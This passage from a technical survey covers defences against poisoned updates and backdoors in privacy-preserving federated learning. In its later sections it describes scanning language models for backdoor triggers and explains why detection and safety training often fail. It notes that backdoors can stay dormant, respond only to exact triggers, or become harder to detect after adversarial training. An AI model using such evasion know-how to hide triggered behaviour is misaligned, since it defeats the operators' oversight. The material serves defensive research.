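Without a second server, clients can hold the shares. Mai, Yan and Pang (2024), in *RFLPA*, use this approach to run a detector called FLTrust, in which the server has a small set of clean training examples. The server trains on them to produce a reference update and gives each client a weight:

weight = max(0, cosine similarity with the reference)

With (4, 4) as the reference, clients A, B, C and D have weights of about 1, while E has a weight of 0.14. Every client must also scale its update to the reference's length, so D's large update gains no extra influence. E's share of the average falls from a fifth to about 3%, which would leave an honest client with almost no influence if its dialect were missing from the server's examples.

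Each training round takes four exchanges of messages. The clients first send one another encrypted shares of their updates through the server. They then calculate shares of the lengths and dot products and combine them. The server checks the lengths and works out the weights. The clients apply these weights to the shares they hold, and the server then reconstructs only the weighted sum.

Mai and colleagues pack several numbers into each share to save traffic, but this could expose partial sums of a dot product to the server. In their example, the dot product of (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1) is 6, and adding the products in pairs gives 0, 15 and −9. Because the server knows the reference vector, it could learn more about the client's update from these partial sums than from the total alone. The clients therefore combine them into the total before the server sees anything.

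For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each client sends and receives about 82.5 MB per round, however many clients take part. At FLiPD's rate of 4 bytes per parameter, an upload would be about 6.4 MB. The two protocols run different detectors, but the difference gives some idea of how much communication clients save when two servers do the computation.

In tests on photographs where 30% of clients were attackers, the model reached 69% accuracy with the defence and 13% with plain averaging when the attackers sent random numbers. When the attackers trained on false labels, accuracy was 69% with the defence and 59% with plain averaging. Without attackers, it was 74% with the defence and 76% with plain averaging. These main results measure accuracy, not the success of a backdoor, and neither attack was tailored to the defence. An informed attacker would have an advantage because the server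 sends the reference to every client.

In ByzSFL, each client calculates its own FLTrust weight and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it used the correct formula. The server then does little more than add encrypted numbers. Fan and colleagues claim that this makes the system about 100 times as fast as existing ones, and they add a two-server design to strengthen its security. The proof doesn't show that an update is harmless, because a client whose backdoored update is similar enough to the reference can truthfully prove that its high weight is correct.

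Clients can also train a model together without a central server. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) shows how to convert many robust aggregation rules into protocols that withstand malicious participants. With 1,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, combining the updates under one such rule took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. That is quick, but modern language models have vastly more parameters.

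### Testing updates on other clients' data

Choi and colleagues replace the server's clean examples with private examples from the clients. In SLVR, clients split both their updates and some of their data into shares, which they send to a committee of computers. The committee can then apply one client's update to the model and measure the updated model's accuracy on another client's examples, without seeing the update or the examples. The result determines how much the update counts.

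Suppose one hospital's update improves the model on its own scans but makes it much worse on scans from the other nine. A size limit would let the update through if it was small enough. SLVR can detect the loss of accuracy and give the update less weight. It can also set limits using statistics from many clients' data while keeping those limits private.

The test data can change along with the clients. When new hospitals join, some test scans can come from their patients, while a server's fixed set might represent only the original members. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues switched from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. They report that earlier methods lost up to 30% of their accuracy or stopped making progress, while SLVR adapted.

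More than half of the committee must be honest. In a committee of three, any two members could combine their shares and read the private data. Clients may submit false test data, so the scoring must tolerate some dishonest testers. Choi and colleagues guarantee a correct sum only if the protocol finishes, because a malicious committee member may be able to stop it.

Unlike the other designs, SLVR also requires clients to send shares of their raw examples off their devices. If the committee's security fails, the attacker gets the examples directly, without having to reconstruct them from an update. Hospitals that chose federated learning to keep scans on their own premises might not accept this, even though no single committee member could read a scan.

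Choi and colleagues' tests included attackers who knew the protocol and designed their updates to defeat it. Under these attacks, they report results on CIFAR-10 up to 50% better than earlier methods. This is stronger evidence than tests with random or mislabelled updates, but the attackers aimed to reduce accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

A backdoor could still go undetected, as it can with any ordinary accuracy test. Private data make the test more representative of the clients, but the committee still does not know which inputs the attacker chose.

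### What the detector's answer gives away

Secure computation hides everything except the result, so a detector that returns too much information can undo the protection. The clearest case is Krum, which ranks updates the same way as Multi-Krum but uses only the best-ranked one, so its result reveals a single client's update.

If the operator expects one attacker among the five clients in the earlier table, Krum chooses C's update, (4, 4). With a server learning rate of 1, the new model minus the old one is exactly C's update, so anyone who receives both models can calculate it, even if the updates were encrypted while Krum compared them. Multi-Krum reduces this problem by averaging several updates. A median also mixes updates from different clients, but when the number of clients is odd, each entry in the result is still one client's exact value.

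Intermediate results can leak information too. BREA, an earlier system that runs Multi-Krum under secret sharing, reveals the distance between every pair of updates to the server. Xhemrishi and colleagues say it is unclear whether these distances reveal anything further. A server can learn little about an update with a million entries from a single distance, but if it already suspects what the update is, the distance might be enough to confirm it.

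RFLPA reveals one similarity score per client to the server in each round. Mai and colleagues prove that the server learns nothing else about individual clients. However, the server chooses the reference used to compute the score, and a malicious server could choose one that makes the score reveal information about a few parameters, such as those for a rare surname. Adding noise to the scores would help, but Mai and colleagues leave this to later work because it might make the detector less useful.

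A list of rejected clients also reveals information about them. If a filter rejects the same hospital in 40 of 50 rounds, the other hospitals can infer that its patients or equipment are probably unusual, even if it has done nothing wrong. For a phone, rejection might suggest that the owner writes in a minority language.

The server can learn more if it sees sums from before and after a rejection. If clients A, B and C send updates of 4, −1 and 10, the total falls from 13 to 3 when C is removed, which reveals C's update of 10. Overlapping groups can leak an update in the same way, though less obviously. In the five-client example from FedGT, suppose the server rejects client 2 and then receives a secure sum of the same updates from the other four clients. The two group sums together contain client 2's update twice and everyone else's once, so subtracting the new sum leaves twice client 2's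 update. The privacy proof covers only the group sums. The remaining clients could avoid this leak by training again before sending the final sum.

FLiPD keeps the filter's decisions in secret shares, so neither server learns which updates the filter rejected, or even how many. This protects honest clients with unusual data, but it also protects attackers, because the operator cannot trace or expel a client that the filter rejects in every round. A consortium could agree to reveal a client's identity only after repeated rejections, but the servers would then have to keep hidden records between rounds.

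Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, hide even the combined model from the server and let clients check that the server has not tampered with it. They assume that clients follow the protocol, so their system does not look for poisoned updates. It might suit hospitals that trust one another but not the cloud company they hire, though it would not protect them if an intruder took over one hospital's computer.

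## Inspecting updates inside trusted hardware

Running a detector such as FLAME on secret shares takes a lot of computation. A program inside a trusted execution environment avoids most of that work because it decrypts the updates and does ordinary arithmetic on them. It can run any detector, and the operator sees only what the program releases.

In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of trusted hardware and cryptography. With one protected server, a small image classifier reached 84.2% accuracy in about 1,210 seconds. With three parties computing on secret shares instead, it had reached only 39% after 2,097 seconds, when the researchers stopped the test.

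### How a phone checks a distant program

A phone can't directly inspect the software running in a data centre, so it relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, the chip computes a hash of the first software the machine loads, that software does the same for the next layer, and so on up to the program that handles the data. The chip signs the first hash with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer, and each layer certifies the next.

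The phone uses this check only on a *key management service*, which runs in trusted hardware and holds the decryption keys. The service then checks the other machines.

1. **Publication.** The operator publishes the code of the key service and enters its hash in a public log. It also logs an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may process the data and how often they may do so.
2. **Checking.** The phone downloads the service's public key, its attestation and the policy. It verifies the signatures and makes sure that the log contains both the service and the policy.
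3. **Upload.** The phone encrypts its data so that only the key service can unlock it. It also ties the policy to the data cryptographically, so nobody can substitute a looser one later.
4. **Key release.** A processing program starts on another protected machine and asks for the key. The service compares the program's attestation with the policy, checks how often the data has already been used, and releases the key only if the policy allows it.
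5. **Result.** The program decrypts the data, does its work and releases only what its code permits. It encrypts any intermediate results before they leave the isolated area.

Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit. Anyone can detect an attempt to change or remove an entry. Phones reject any policy that is not in the log, so outsiders can find every accepted policy there instead of examining phone after phone.

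Outsiders can use the log to find a bad policy, but it does not stop an operator from publishing one. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor. As of the March 2025 revision of their paper, Google's production system did not use this option.

Publishing the code also lets attackers learn how a detector works, and many defences failed in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues when the attacker had full knowledge of them. Google's design lets an operator keep some code secret, but only code that handles one person's data at a time. Secret code that processed several people's data together could undermine the privacy guarantee, so a detector that compares clients would have to be public. The operator might still be able to keep the detector's thresholds secret by loading them when the program starts.

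### Google's path to trusted hardware

Google first relied on masks and noise. By 2024, it was using secure aggregation to train keyboard models with millions of parameters on thousands of phones per round.

In 2024, Daly and colleagues described three limits of these systems. Outsiders could not verify what the server did, including whether it added the noise. Coordinating thousands of unreliable phones in every round made them hard to run. And the phones' networks, memory and processors limited models to about 10–20 million parameters.

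Eichner and colleagues had published their hardware design in April of that year. Under this design, phones would still calculate updates, but protected machines would combine them. Google first used the design for statistics rather than training. Van Overveldt and Ramage announced this use in March 2025 in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) describes a more ambitious use of trusted hardware in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. If users agree to help improve the app, their phones may upload encrypted transcripts. A language model with 4 billion parameters runs inside that hardware and sorts the transcripts by topic. Google receives only noisy totals for each topic, with ε = 1 per user in the published example. A backdoor detector would need the same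 kind of access to readable private data.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) describes a different approach from Google, which combines trusted hardware with a new form of secure aggregation. Each phone sends one encrypted message, the server adds up the messages without decrypting them, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the noisy total. The trusted hardware never holds one person's readable data, so a flaw in the hardware would not expose that data. But a detector running on that hardware could not read individual contributions either. Google built the system for statistics about SafetyCore, an Android safety service, not for training models.

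### Moving the training to the server

On October 2, 2026, Google Research announced a new federated learning system, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Each phone uploads its encrypted training data once and no longer calculates updates. A public Python program then trains the model on protected machines. One machine runs the program and passes heavy calculations to others after checking their code.

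The new system goes against the advice of Avent and colleagues to send only updates, even to trusted hardware. It also doesn't fit the older definition of federated learning, in which raw data stays with the client. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a definition based instead on whether clients control how their data is used, wherever it is processed.

Outsiders can read the whole training program, because the access policy contains its text, and they can inspect the software that runs it. They can check how the program adds noise and whether it enforces a maximum privacy budget. They can also see how the program uses the settings that the operator loads at startup, but not the settings themselves. In the old system, phone owners could inspect only the software on their phones, and even that took considerable effort.

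These checks do not stop the operator from planting a backdoor in the finished model before sending it to phones.

Daly, Xiao and colleagues compared the old and new systems on Japanese and English keyboard models:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: devices that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| English model: most rounds one device took part in, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
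| English model: relative noise needed for the same privacy budget | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English model in live use: privacy budget | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model in live use: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The budgets in the table use a measure called *zCDP*, for which smaller values also mean stronger privacy. A standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives an ε of at most about 8.3 for the old system and 4.7 for the new one.

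In the old system, the server had to use whichever phones were available, so some took part often and many never did. The new system collects the data before training starts, about six days' worth for the Japanese model, so it can spread each phone's contributions evenly over the rounds. The spacing helps because the noise in each round is designed to offset some of the noise from earlier rounds, which works better when one phone's contributions are far apart.

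In the live test, which included 3.5 million devices per group, the new English model did about as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. The gains in this test were stronger privacy and faster training.

The system has so far trained models with up to 10 million parameters. Daly, Xiao and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the trusted hardware and faster communication between machines.

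### No documented check for backdoors

None of these Google publications describes a check for poisoned data or backdoors. Any check in the new system that compared different people's data would have to be part of a public program, so outsiders could look for it in the log.

Even without such a check, moving the training to the server limits what an attacker can do. The trusted program calculates every update, so an attacker who controls a phone can falsify its data but cannot manipulate the update. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who could only falsify data needed far more clients than one who could also manipulate updates. At the privacy budget used in the live test, the noise guarantees little extra protection.

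An operator could add a detector to the training program, where it could read the training data as well as the updates. This might help distinguish attackers from honest clients with unusual data. For example, a detector in trusted hardware could check whether client E's odd update in the earlier table came from varied sentences or from one sentence repeated hundreds of times, without showing any of them to the operator. Google has not published a test of this idea, and attackers could respond by varying their sentences.

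Tracing an attacker would be harder. The access policy fixes which programs are permitted before the phone uploads anything, so the operator could not write a new program to investigate a complaint. It would have to include a general tracing program from the start. The decryption keys also expire. If they lasted 30 days, an example limit used by Daly, Xiao and colleagues, a backdoor discovered after three months could no longer be traced to the data that caused it.

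### Restarts and withheld updates

Trusted hardware prevents the operator from reading or altering the program's memory, but the operator can still restart the machine from an older saved state or block messages to it. Wu and colleagues found that an operator could use these powers to bias which clients are selected and expose individual updates.

In one test, the operator kept out clients who had photographs of trucks. The model trained on a single protected server recognised only 12.5% of trucks, compared with 84% under DIST-FL, the system Wu and colleagues propose. In another test, the operator tried to cut the number of participants per round from 50 to 20. Accuracy was 72% with the single server and 86.6% with DIST-FL.

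Withholding updates could also defeat a detector. FLAME, for example, assumes that most of the updates it receives are honest. An operator who withheld enough honest updates could leave malicious updates in the majority without changing the detector's code.

DIST-FL divides the job among several servers with trusted hardware. More than half of them must have honest operators, so a group of five tolerates two dishonest operators. The servers keep a shared ledger to which they can only add entries. It records the result of each round and the random number used to select the clients, so restarting one machine doesn't give its operator a second attempt at a round.

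The ledger alone does not stop a server from ignoring updates. In each round, the server in charge therefore sends the others a list of the updates it has received, and they supply any that are missing. Before it can combine the updates, it needs confirmations from enough servers to guarantee that at least one of them is honest, which means three in the example with five servers.

Wu and colleagues tested DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines in three cities, with up to 3,400 simulated clients. Training took about 2,350 seconds, almost twice as long as with one protected server. The largest model tested was 13.1 MB. Computing on secret shares took about four times as long as DIST-FL at the sizes the researchers consider practical.

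The requirement for honest operators is a serious limitation. If one company runs all five servers and is dishonest, no server has an honest operator. Hospitals could each run a server, but a phone maker would need independent partners. Wu and colleagues also say that standard robust aggregation inside the hardware can readily deal with malicious clients, but the benchmark by Dao and colleagues gives little reason to believe this.

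Google's key service deals with part of the problem by recording how far each training run has progressed. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because resuming earlier would make it release a second version of a model it had already released, with different noise. Comparing the two versions could reveal more about the data than the privacy budget allows.

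Wu and colleagues reviewed existing systems and found that Google's earlier design prevented repeated aggregation but not biased selection. Biased selection may do less harm to privacy there, because the design by Eichner and colleagues protects each person even if all the other participants are fake. It could still damage the model, and privacy noise does not restore the honest updates that the operator withheld.

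### Letting clients audit the server

Clients can help detect an operator who restarts the hardware from an old state. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) proposes a system with one protected server and a few clients chosen at random each round to act as auditors. The hardware produces a proof that the server has used the latest record of who took part and what noise it added. If the auditors reject the proof, the hardware does not complete the aggregation.

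Choosing auditors at random makes it hard for a dishonest operator to rely on clients it controls. If a tenth of all clients collude with the operator and eight auditors must all approve the proof, the chance that all eight are colluders is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The real protocol is more complicated because some auditors drop out and others may falsely report a problem, but Takagi and Hasegawa aim for a similar probability.

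The system does not need a group of independent server operators, and it can recover if its one protected machine crashes. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that some multi-server systems cannot recover if most of their machines crash. They keep the code inside the hardware small so experts can verify it more easily. They report that auditing adds a small, constant amount of work for clients.

The audits protect the privacy guarantee and do not look for backdoors. If the hardware also ran a detector, similar proofs could show that the server had run it correctly, but not that the detector had caught every attacker.

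### Trusting the chip

A phone trusts a protected machine because the chip's manufacturer vouches for it. If someone stole the manufacturer's signing keys, or a government forced the manufacturer to certify a fake machine, phones could send their data to a machine whose contents others could read.

Eichner and colleagues argue that this arrangement divides trust between the chip maker and the operator. Privacy fails only if the hardware is broken and someone running the system exploits it. This is good protection against an outside intruder, who has to defeat both the hardware and the operator, but the hardware is the only protection against a dishonest operator.

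Relying on more than one manufacturer would reduce the risk. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), when Apple's AI service runs on Google's cloud, Apple requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for any component that could leak user data. The service answers people's requests rather than training models, but federated learning could use the same precaution.

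Trusted hardware also has known weaknesses. Eichner and colleagues do not guarantee that the first version of their system protects against physical attacks, side channels or processor flaws. They say physical attacks require great skill and have no known remedy. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels.

Detectors are probably harder to protect from side channels than plain sums. A program that adds up updates can access memory in the same order whatever the numbers are, but one that sorts, clusters or discards updates normally takes different steps for different data, and an observer might learn something from the pattern. Programmers can hide these differences, but Eichner and colleagues say the general method for hiding memory access adds significant overhead.

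The system from May 2026 avoids much of this risk by keeping individual contributions encrypted inside the hardware, but this also prevents ordinary inspection. A two-server detector could instead run on protected machines from different manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to break into both. This would bring back much of the overhead that trusted hardware was supposed to avoid.

The consequences of a hardware failure also depend on what clients upload. In Google's new system, a failure could expose the training data itself. The keys expire, which limits how long the data is at risk. But trusted hardware has no reliable clock of its own, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe the enforcement of this limit as "best-effort".

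### Attesting the client's training

Clients can also use trusted hardware to prove to the server that they trained the model correctly. Daly, Xiao and colleagues cite Intel's OpenFL, in which clients train inside trusted hardware. The server's hardware checks which code produced an update before accepting it.

This approach would let the server accept masked updates without reading them. A client that had altered the training code or written its own update could not produce a valid attestation. As in Google's new system, an attacker would have to rely on poisoned data, but here the raw data would stay with the client.

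Trusted hardware on the client's side suits hospitals better than phones. A hospital can buy a server that has it, but Eichner and colleagues say that it is not widely available on phones. However, the hospital would keep the server on its own premises, so a hostile hospital would have more opportunity to attack it physically than someone trying to break into a distant data centre.

Attested training cannot show that the data is correct. If a hospital's files label certain tumours as healthy tissue, the approved program will train on those labels, and the attestation will still be valid. *VerifiableFL* (2024) aims to support claims about the training algorithm, which data a client used and how the client cleaned that data. Such a claim could show that the hospital used the dataset it promised to use, but not that the labels were correct.

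A scanner could sign its images to make it harder for a client to invent them. But someone still has to label the images, and wrong labels on genuine scans can be enough to create a backdoor.

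## Testing the model instead of the updates

Secure aggregation hides the updates from the server, but not the model they produce. A backdoor can reach users only through that model, so the server could look for backdoors there and leave the updates hidden. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss backdoors, so researchers have tried comparing models or group averages with one another, asking clients to test each new model on their own data, and searching the finished model for a *trigger*, the word or pattern that sets off a backdoor.

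### Comparing group averages

*Meta Federated Learning* (Aramoon, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides each update within a group's total, as SAFELearning does. The server then applies an existing defence, such as Krum or the median, to the groups' averages instead of to individual updates.

They argue that averages are easier to check because they vary less. If an entry has variance σ² across all P clients, its variance across the averages of groups of c clients is:

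σ² / c × (P − c) / (P − 1)

With 300 clients in groups of five, the standard deviation falls to 44% of its original value. As with group sums, an attacker who sends an update of normal size is still harder to spot than without groups. But one who sends an update five times as large to make up for the averaging stands out more than twice as much. Group averages therefore help mainly against attackers who rely on large updates.

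The tests used images of traffic signs and house numbers. In one test, the backdoor made the model read an 80 speed limit sign as 50 if the image had a white square in the corner. For all six defences that Aramoon and colleagues tried, backdoors succeeded less often when the defence used group averages instead of individual updates, and Krum improved most. Norm bounds and privacy noise still did not stop the stronger of the two attacks.

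However, the comparison favours groups because the server checked the same number of items in both systems, and the same number were bad. When 15 clients send individual updates, three attackers make up 20% of the clients. Three attackers can also spoil three of 15 groups of five, but they make up only 4% of the 75 clients. If 20% of clients were malicious in both systems, about two thirds of the groups would contain an attacker, and a defence that relies on an honest majority of groups would fail.

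### Comparing each model with earlier ones

The server can also compare each round's model with those of earlier rounds, which requires no groups and reveals no more than secure aggregation already does. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) compare the models' mistakes class by class, expecting a new backdoor to have side effects. For example, teaching a model to classify cars against a striped background as birds may also change how it classifies other cars and birds.

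Suppose successive models misclassify 30, 31, 29 and 30 of the cars in a test set of 1,000 images, and the next one misclassifies 42. The jump of 12 stands out, although it lowers overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. For each class, BaFFLe counts the images of that class that the model labels as something else, and the other images that it wrongly labels as that class. With ten classes, each round gives 20 changes in these counts, and BaFFLe checks whether the latest set of changes is unusually far from earlier sets.

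The server needs labelled data for this test, and a small dataset gives unreliable results. When the server tested alone, using 20 earlier models for comparison, it missed no backdoors but rejected 11–19% of the good models for photographs and up to 18% of the good models for handwriting.

### Asking clients to vote

BaFFLe works better when clients do the testing, because together they have more varied data. A round with voting has four steps:

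1. **Training.** Clients train as usual, and secure aggregation gives the server a candidate model.
2. **Distribution.** The server sends the candidate and a series of earlier accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients.
3. **Testing.** Each of these clients compares the candidate's mistakes on its own data with those of the earlier models, and votes to accept or reject it.
4. **Decision.** If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and goes back to the previous model. The default threshold in the tests was five votes.

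The clients vote on the combined model, so nobody needs to see an individual update. The table shows the results when the server voted along with the clients. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between them.

| Earlier models used | Photographs: backdoors missed | Photographs: good models rejected | Handwriting: backdoors missed | Handwriting: good models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
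| 10 | 0% | 2–4% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 3–4% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–20% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0% |

The results with 20 earlier models are excellent, but with ten earlier models the voters missed every attack on the handwriting model. An operator would have to plant backdoors in its own system to find out how many work best. Each setting included at most 15 attacks, and in all of them a single client tried to replace the model in one round. An attacker who makes many small changes might cause no sudden jump in mistakes, and each accepted change would become part of the history used to judge the next.

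Voting adds fairly little overhead for small models. A 4% false alarm rate wastes about 40 of every 1,000 good rounds. With 10 MB models, each voter downloads about 200 MB of earlier models, which Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce to about 20 MB. To save time, clients can check the previous round's model just before they start training on it.

Voting can't start at the beginning of training, when the model changes so much from round to round that good models look suspicious. In one experiment, Andreina and colleagues started the voting after about 500 rounds. Backdoors already planted in the photograph model disappeared almost immediately, and voters caught all but one of the later attacks across both tasks.

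None of the voters in these tests had examples that would set off the backdoor, so they could notice only its side effects. A backdoor with no visible side effects would therefore pass the vote. The side effects were probably easier to notice in the handwriting test, where the attack mislabelled a whole class of characters and every voter noticed it.

Andreina and colleagues also tested attackers who adjusted the backdoor until it passed the check on their own data. The combined vote of clients and server still caught every attack, probably because the attackers could not see the voters' data. But in *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) tested BaFFLe against an attack designed to be inconspicuous, and the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. This result may understate how well BaFFLe can work, because they were testing a competitor to their own system on a less fully trained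 model, but it does show that the near-perfect published figures don't hold for every attack.

If three of the ten voters are malicious, rejecting a model must take at least four votes, or those three could reject every good model. At least four of the seven honest voters then have to notice a backdoor for the model to be rejected. In the hardest tests, only about half of the voters noticed it, which would be three or four out of seven. Three malicious voters in ten is therefore about the limit, as Andreina and colleagues also calculate.

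Random selection makes this a small problem for phones. If 5% of all clients are malicious, a group of ten voters will include four or more of them only about once in 1,000 rounds. If the only clients were ten hospitals, all of them would vote every time, so four compromised hospitals could block training or help a backdoored model pass in any round.

### Voting on individual updates

CrowdGuard has clients vote on each client's model separately, so the server can remove a malicious contribution and keep the others. But sending the models to the voters would expose each model to every voter as well as the server. CrowdGuard therefore requires trusted hardware at the server and at every voting client, and sends the models only to programs running inside that hardware.

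Each program runs its client's data through all the models and compares the results at every layer of the network. An attacker can keep the final answers on ordinary images unchanged, but Rieger and colleagues argue that a working backdoor has to change some of the earlier layers. The program repeatedly discards the smaller group of unusual models until statistical tests find no significant differences among the rest. A malicious client can't alter the program but can feed it false data, so the server also discards the smaller group of votes before choosing the most common verdict.

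In tests on small photographs and handwritten digits, CrowdGuard correctly classified every model as malicious or honest, even when 49% of the clients were malicious. The only exception was the first round of training from scratch, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor did not work after that round. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds inside the trusted hardware and 18.1 seconds on the same type of processor without it.

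Such perfect scores need independent confirmation, because FLAME also rejected every poisoned model in one of its designers' tests but did badly in the later benchmark by Dao and colleagues. The hardware requirement suits hospitals better than phones, but a failure in one hospital's hardware could expose every other hospital's model.

Participants can also compare the triggers they find. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) study a system without a central server, in which each participant searches its neighbours' models for a small image pattern that causes a particular mistake. A participant working alone raises many false alarms when clients' data differ. But different participants' reconstructions of a real trigger look alike, while false triggers look like unrelated random patterns. Rejecting only models with matching triggers cut the backdoor's success rate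 from over 70% to below 7%. The method does not protect privacy, because participants have to read one another's models. Clients could in principle compare triggers found in a securely combined model instead, but Biswas and colleagues designed their method for individual models.

### Scanning the finished model

Once training is over, an operator can search the finished model for a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for language models. It works in four steps:

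1. **Extraction.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. **Searching for fragments.** It looks for fragments that keep recurring in this output, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
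3. **Scoring.** It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Confirmation.** It checks whether any of the ten most suspicious fragments changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

A low score suggests that the fragment is a trigger. *Attention* measures how strongly one part of the input influences the processing of another, and a trigger tends to have little influence on how the model processes the rest. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the output is. If a prompt normally leaves eight equally likely next words, the entropy is 3 bits, but if a trigger makes one word certain, the entropy falls to zero. The last term is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much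 each signal counts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile phrase when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In three of the five fixed-phrase models it missed, the scanner selected pieces of the phrase instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments it had collected.

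The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

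The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner is meant to work without knowing what the backdoor does, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights and a different confirmation test for each of their two backdoors. The test for the fixed phrase measures whether answers to unrelated questions become similar, and the other test counts security flaws in code. A backdoor that inserts a different advertisement into each answer might pass both. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner could use other tests, but an operator would have to guess which behaviour to test for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and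 may miss other types of backdoor, and recommends combining it with other defences.

The federated operator has the files, but the scanner may work less well on its model. Half of the examples used to poison the test models contained the backdoor. In federated training, a few malicious clients would supply a much smaller share of the data, so the model might not memorise their examples well enough to repeat them. Privacy noise limits memorisation further, so it could weaken the scanner even when it doesn't remove the backdoor.

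Triggers defined by meaning are also harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the extraction step on a model that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The sampling method was simpler than Microsoft's, so this did not test the full scanner. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

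A backdoor designed to stay dormant got past most of the six published defences tried on it, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

### Finding the culprit and rolling back

A vote or scan of the combined model can reveal a backdoor, but not which client planted it. BaFFLe therefore has to discard a whole round, including every honest client's work, to stop one attacker. Testing clients in groups narrows the search to a group, and only a test of individual updates, such as CrowdGuard's, can identify the attacker.

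This becomes a serious problem in large rounds, which are likely to contain an attacker. If 1% of clients were malicious and voters caught every attack, a system with 100 clients per round would discard nearly two thirds of its rounds. An attacker who only wanted to stop the training could send obvious backdoors on purpose.

These tests also start only after the malicious update has become part of the model. Voting can still reject the candidate model before the next round builds on it, so restoring the previous model loses only one round of training. By the time an operator scans a finished model, honest clients may have trained on top of the backdoor for hundreds of rounds.

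If the operator learns the trigger later, it can test saved models to find when the backdoor appeared. With 1,000 saved models, it would test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, which takes about ten tests. This works only if the backdoor stayed in the model after it appeared. A backdoor that grew gradually may have no clear starting point.

The operator can then go back to a clean model, but it loses all later progress. It still doesn't know which client was responsible, so the attacker may take part again when training resumes. The operator would need another defence for the repeated rounds, such as a tighter norm bound.

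### Removing a backdoor by further training

Further training on clean data could remove the backdoor without losing this progress, but the evidence is too limited and mixed to say how often it works. It largely worked in the medical experiment by Zhu, Dai and colleagues, but not against the strongly planted backdoors that Fenaux and colleagues tested.

Safety training, which is meant to make a language model's answers helpful and harmless, has a poor record of removing backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard forms of safety training failed to remove them. One form, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. *From Poisoned to Aware* also says that existing safety training largely fails against backdoors, because their triggers are hard to uncover. It proposes training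 a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which defenders could then use against the backdoor.

An operator who knows the trigger can target the backdoor and measure whether it still works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Switching off certain internal features could suppress this behaviour, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response.

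Without knowing the trigger, an operator can't tell whether further training has removed the backdoor or only made it harder to find. Even an operator that knows the trigger can test only for that backdoor, and the model may contain others.
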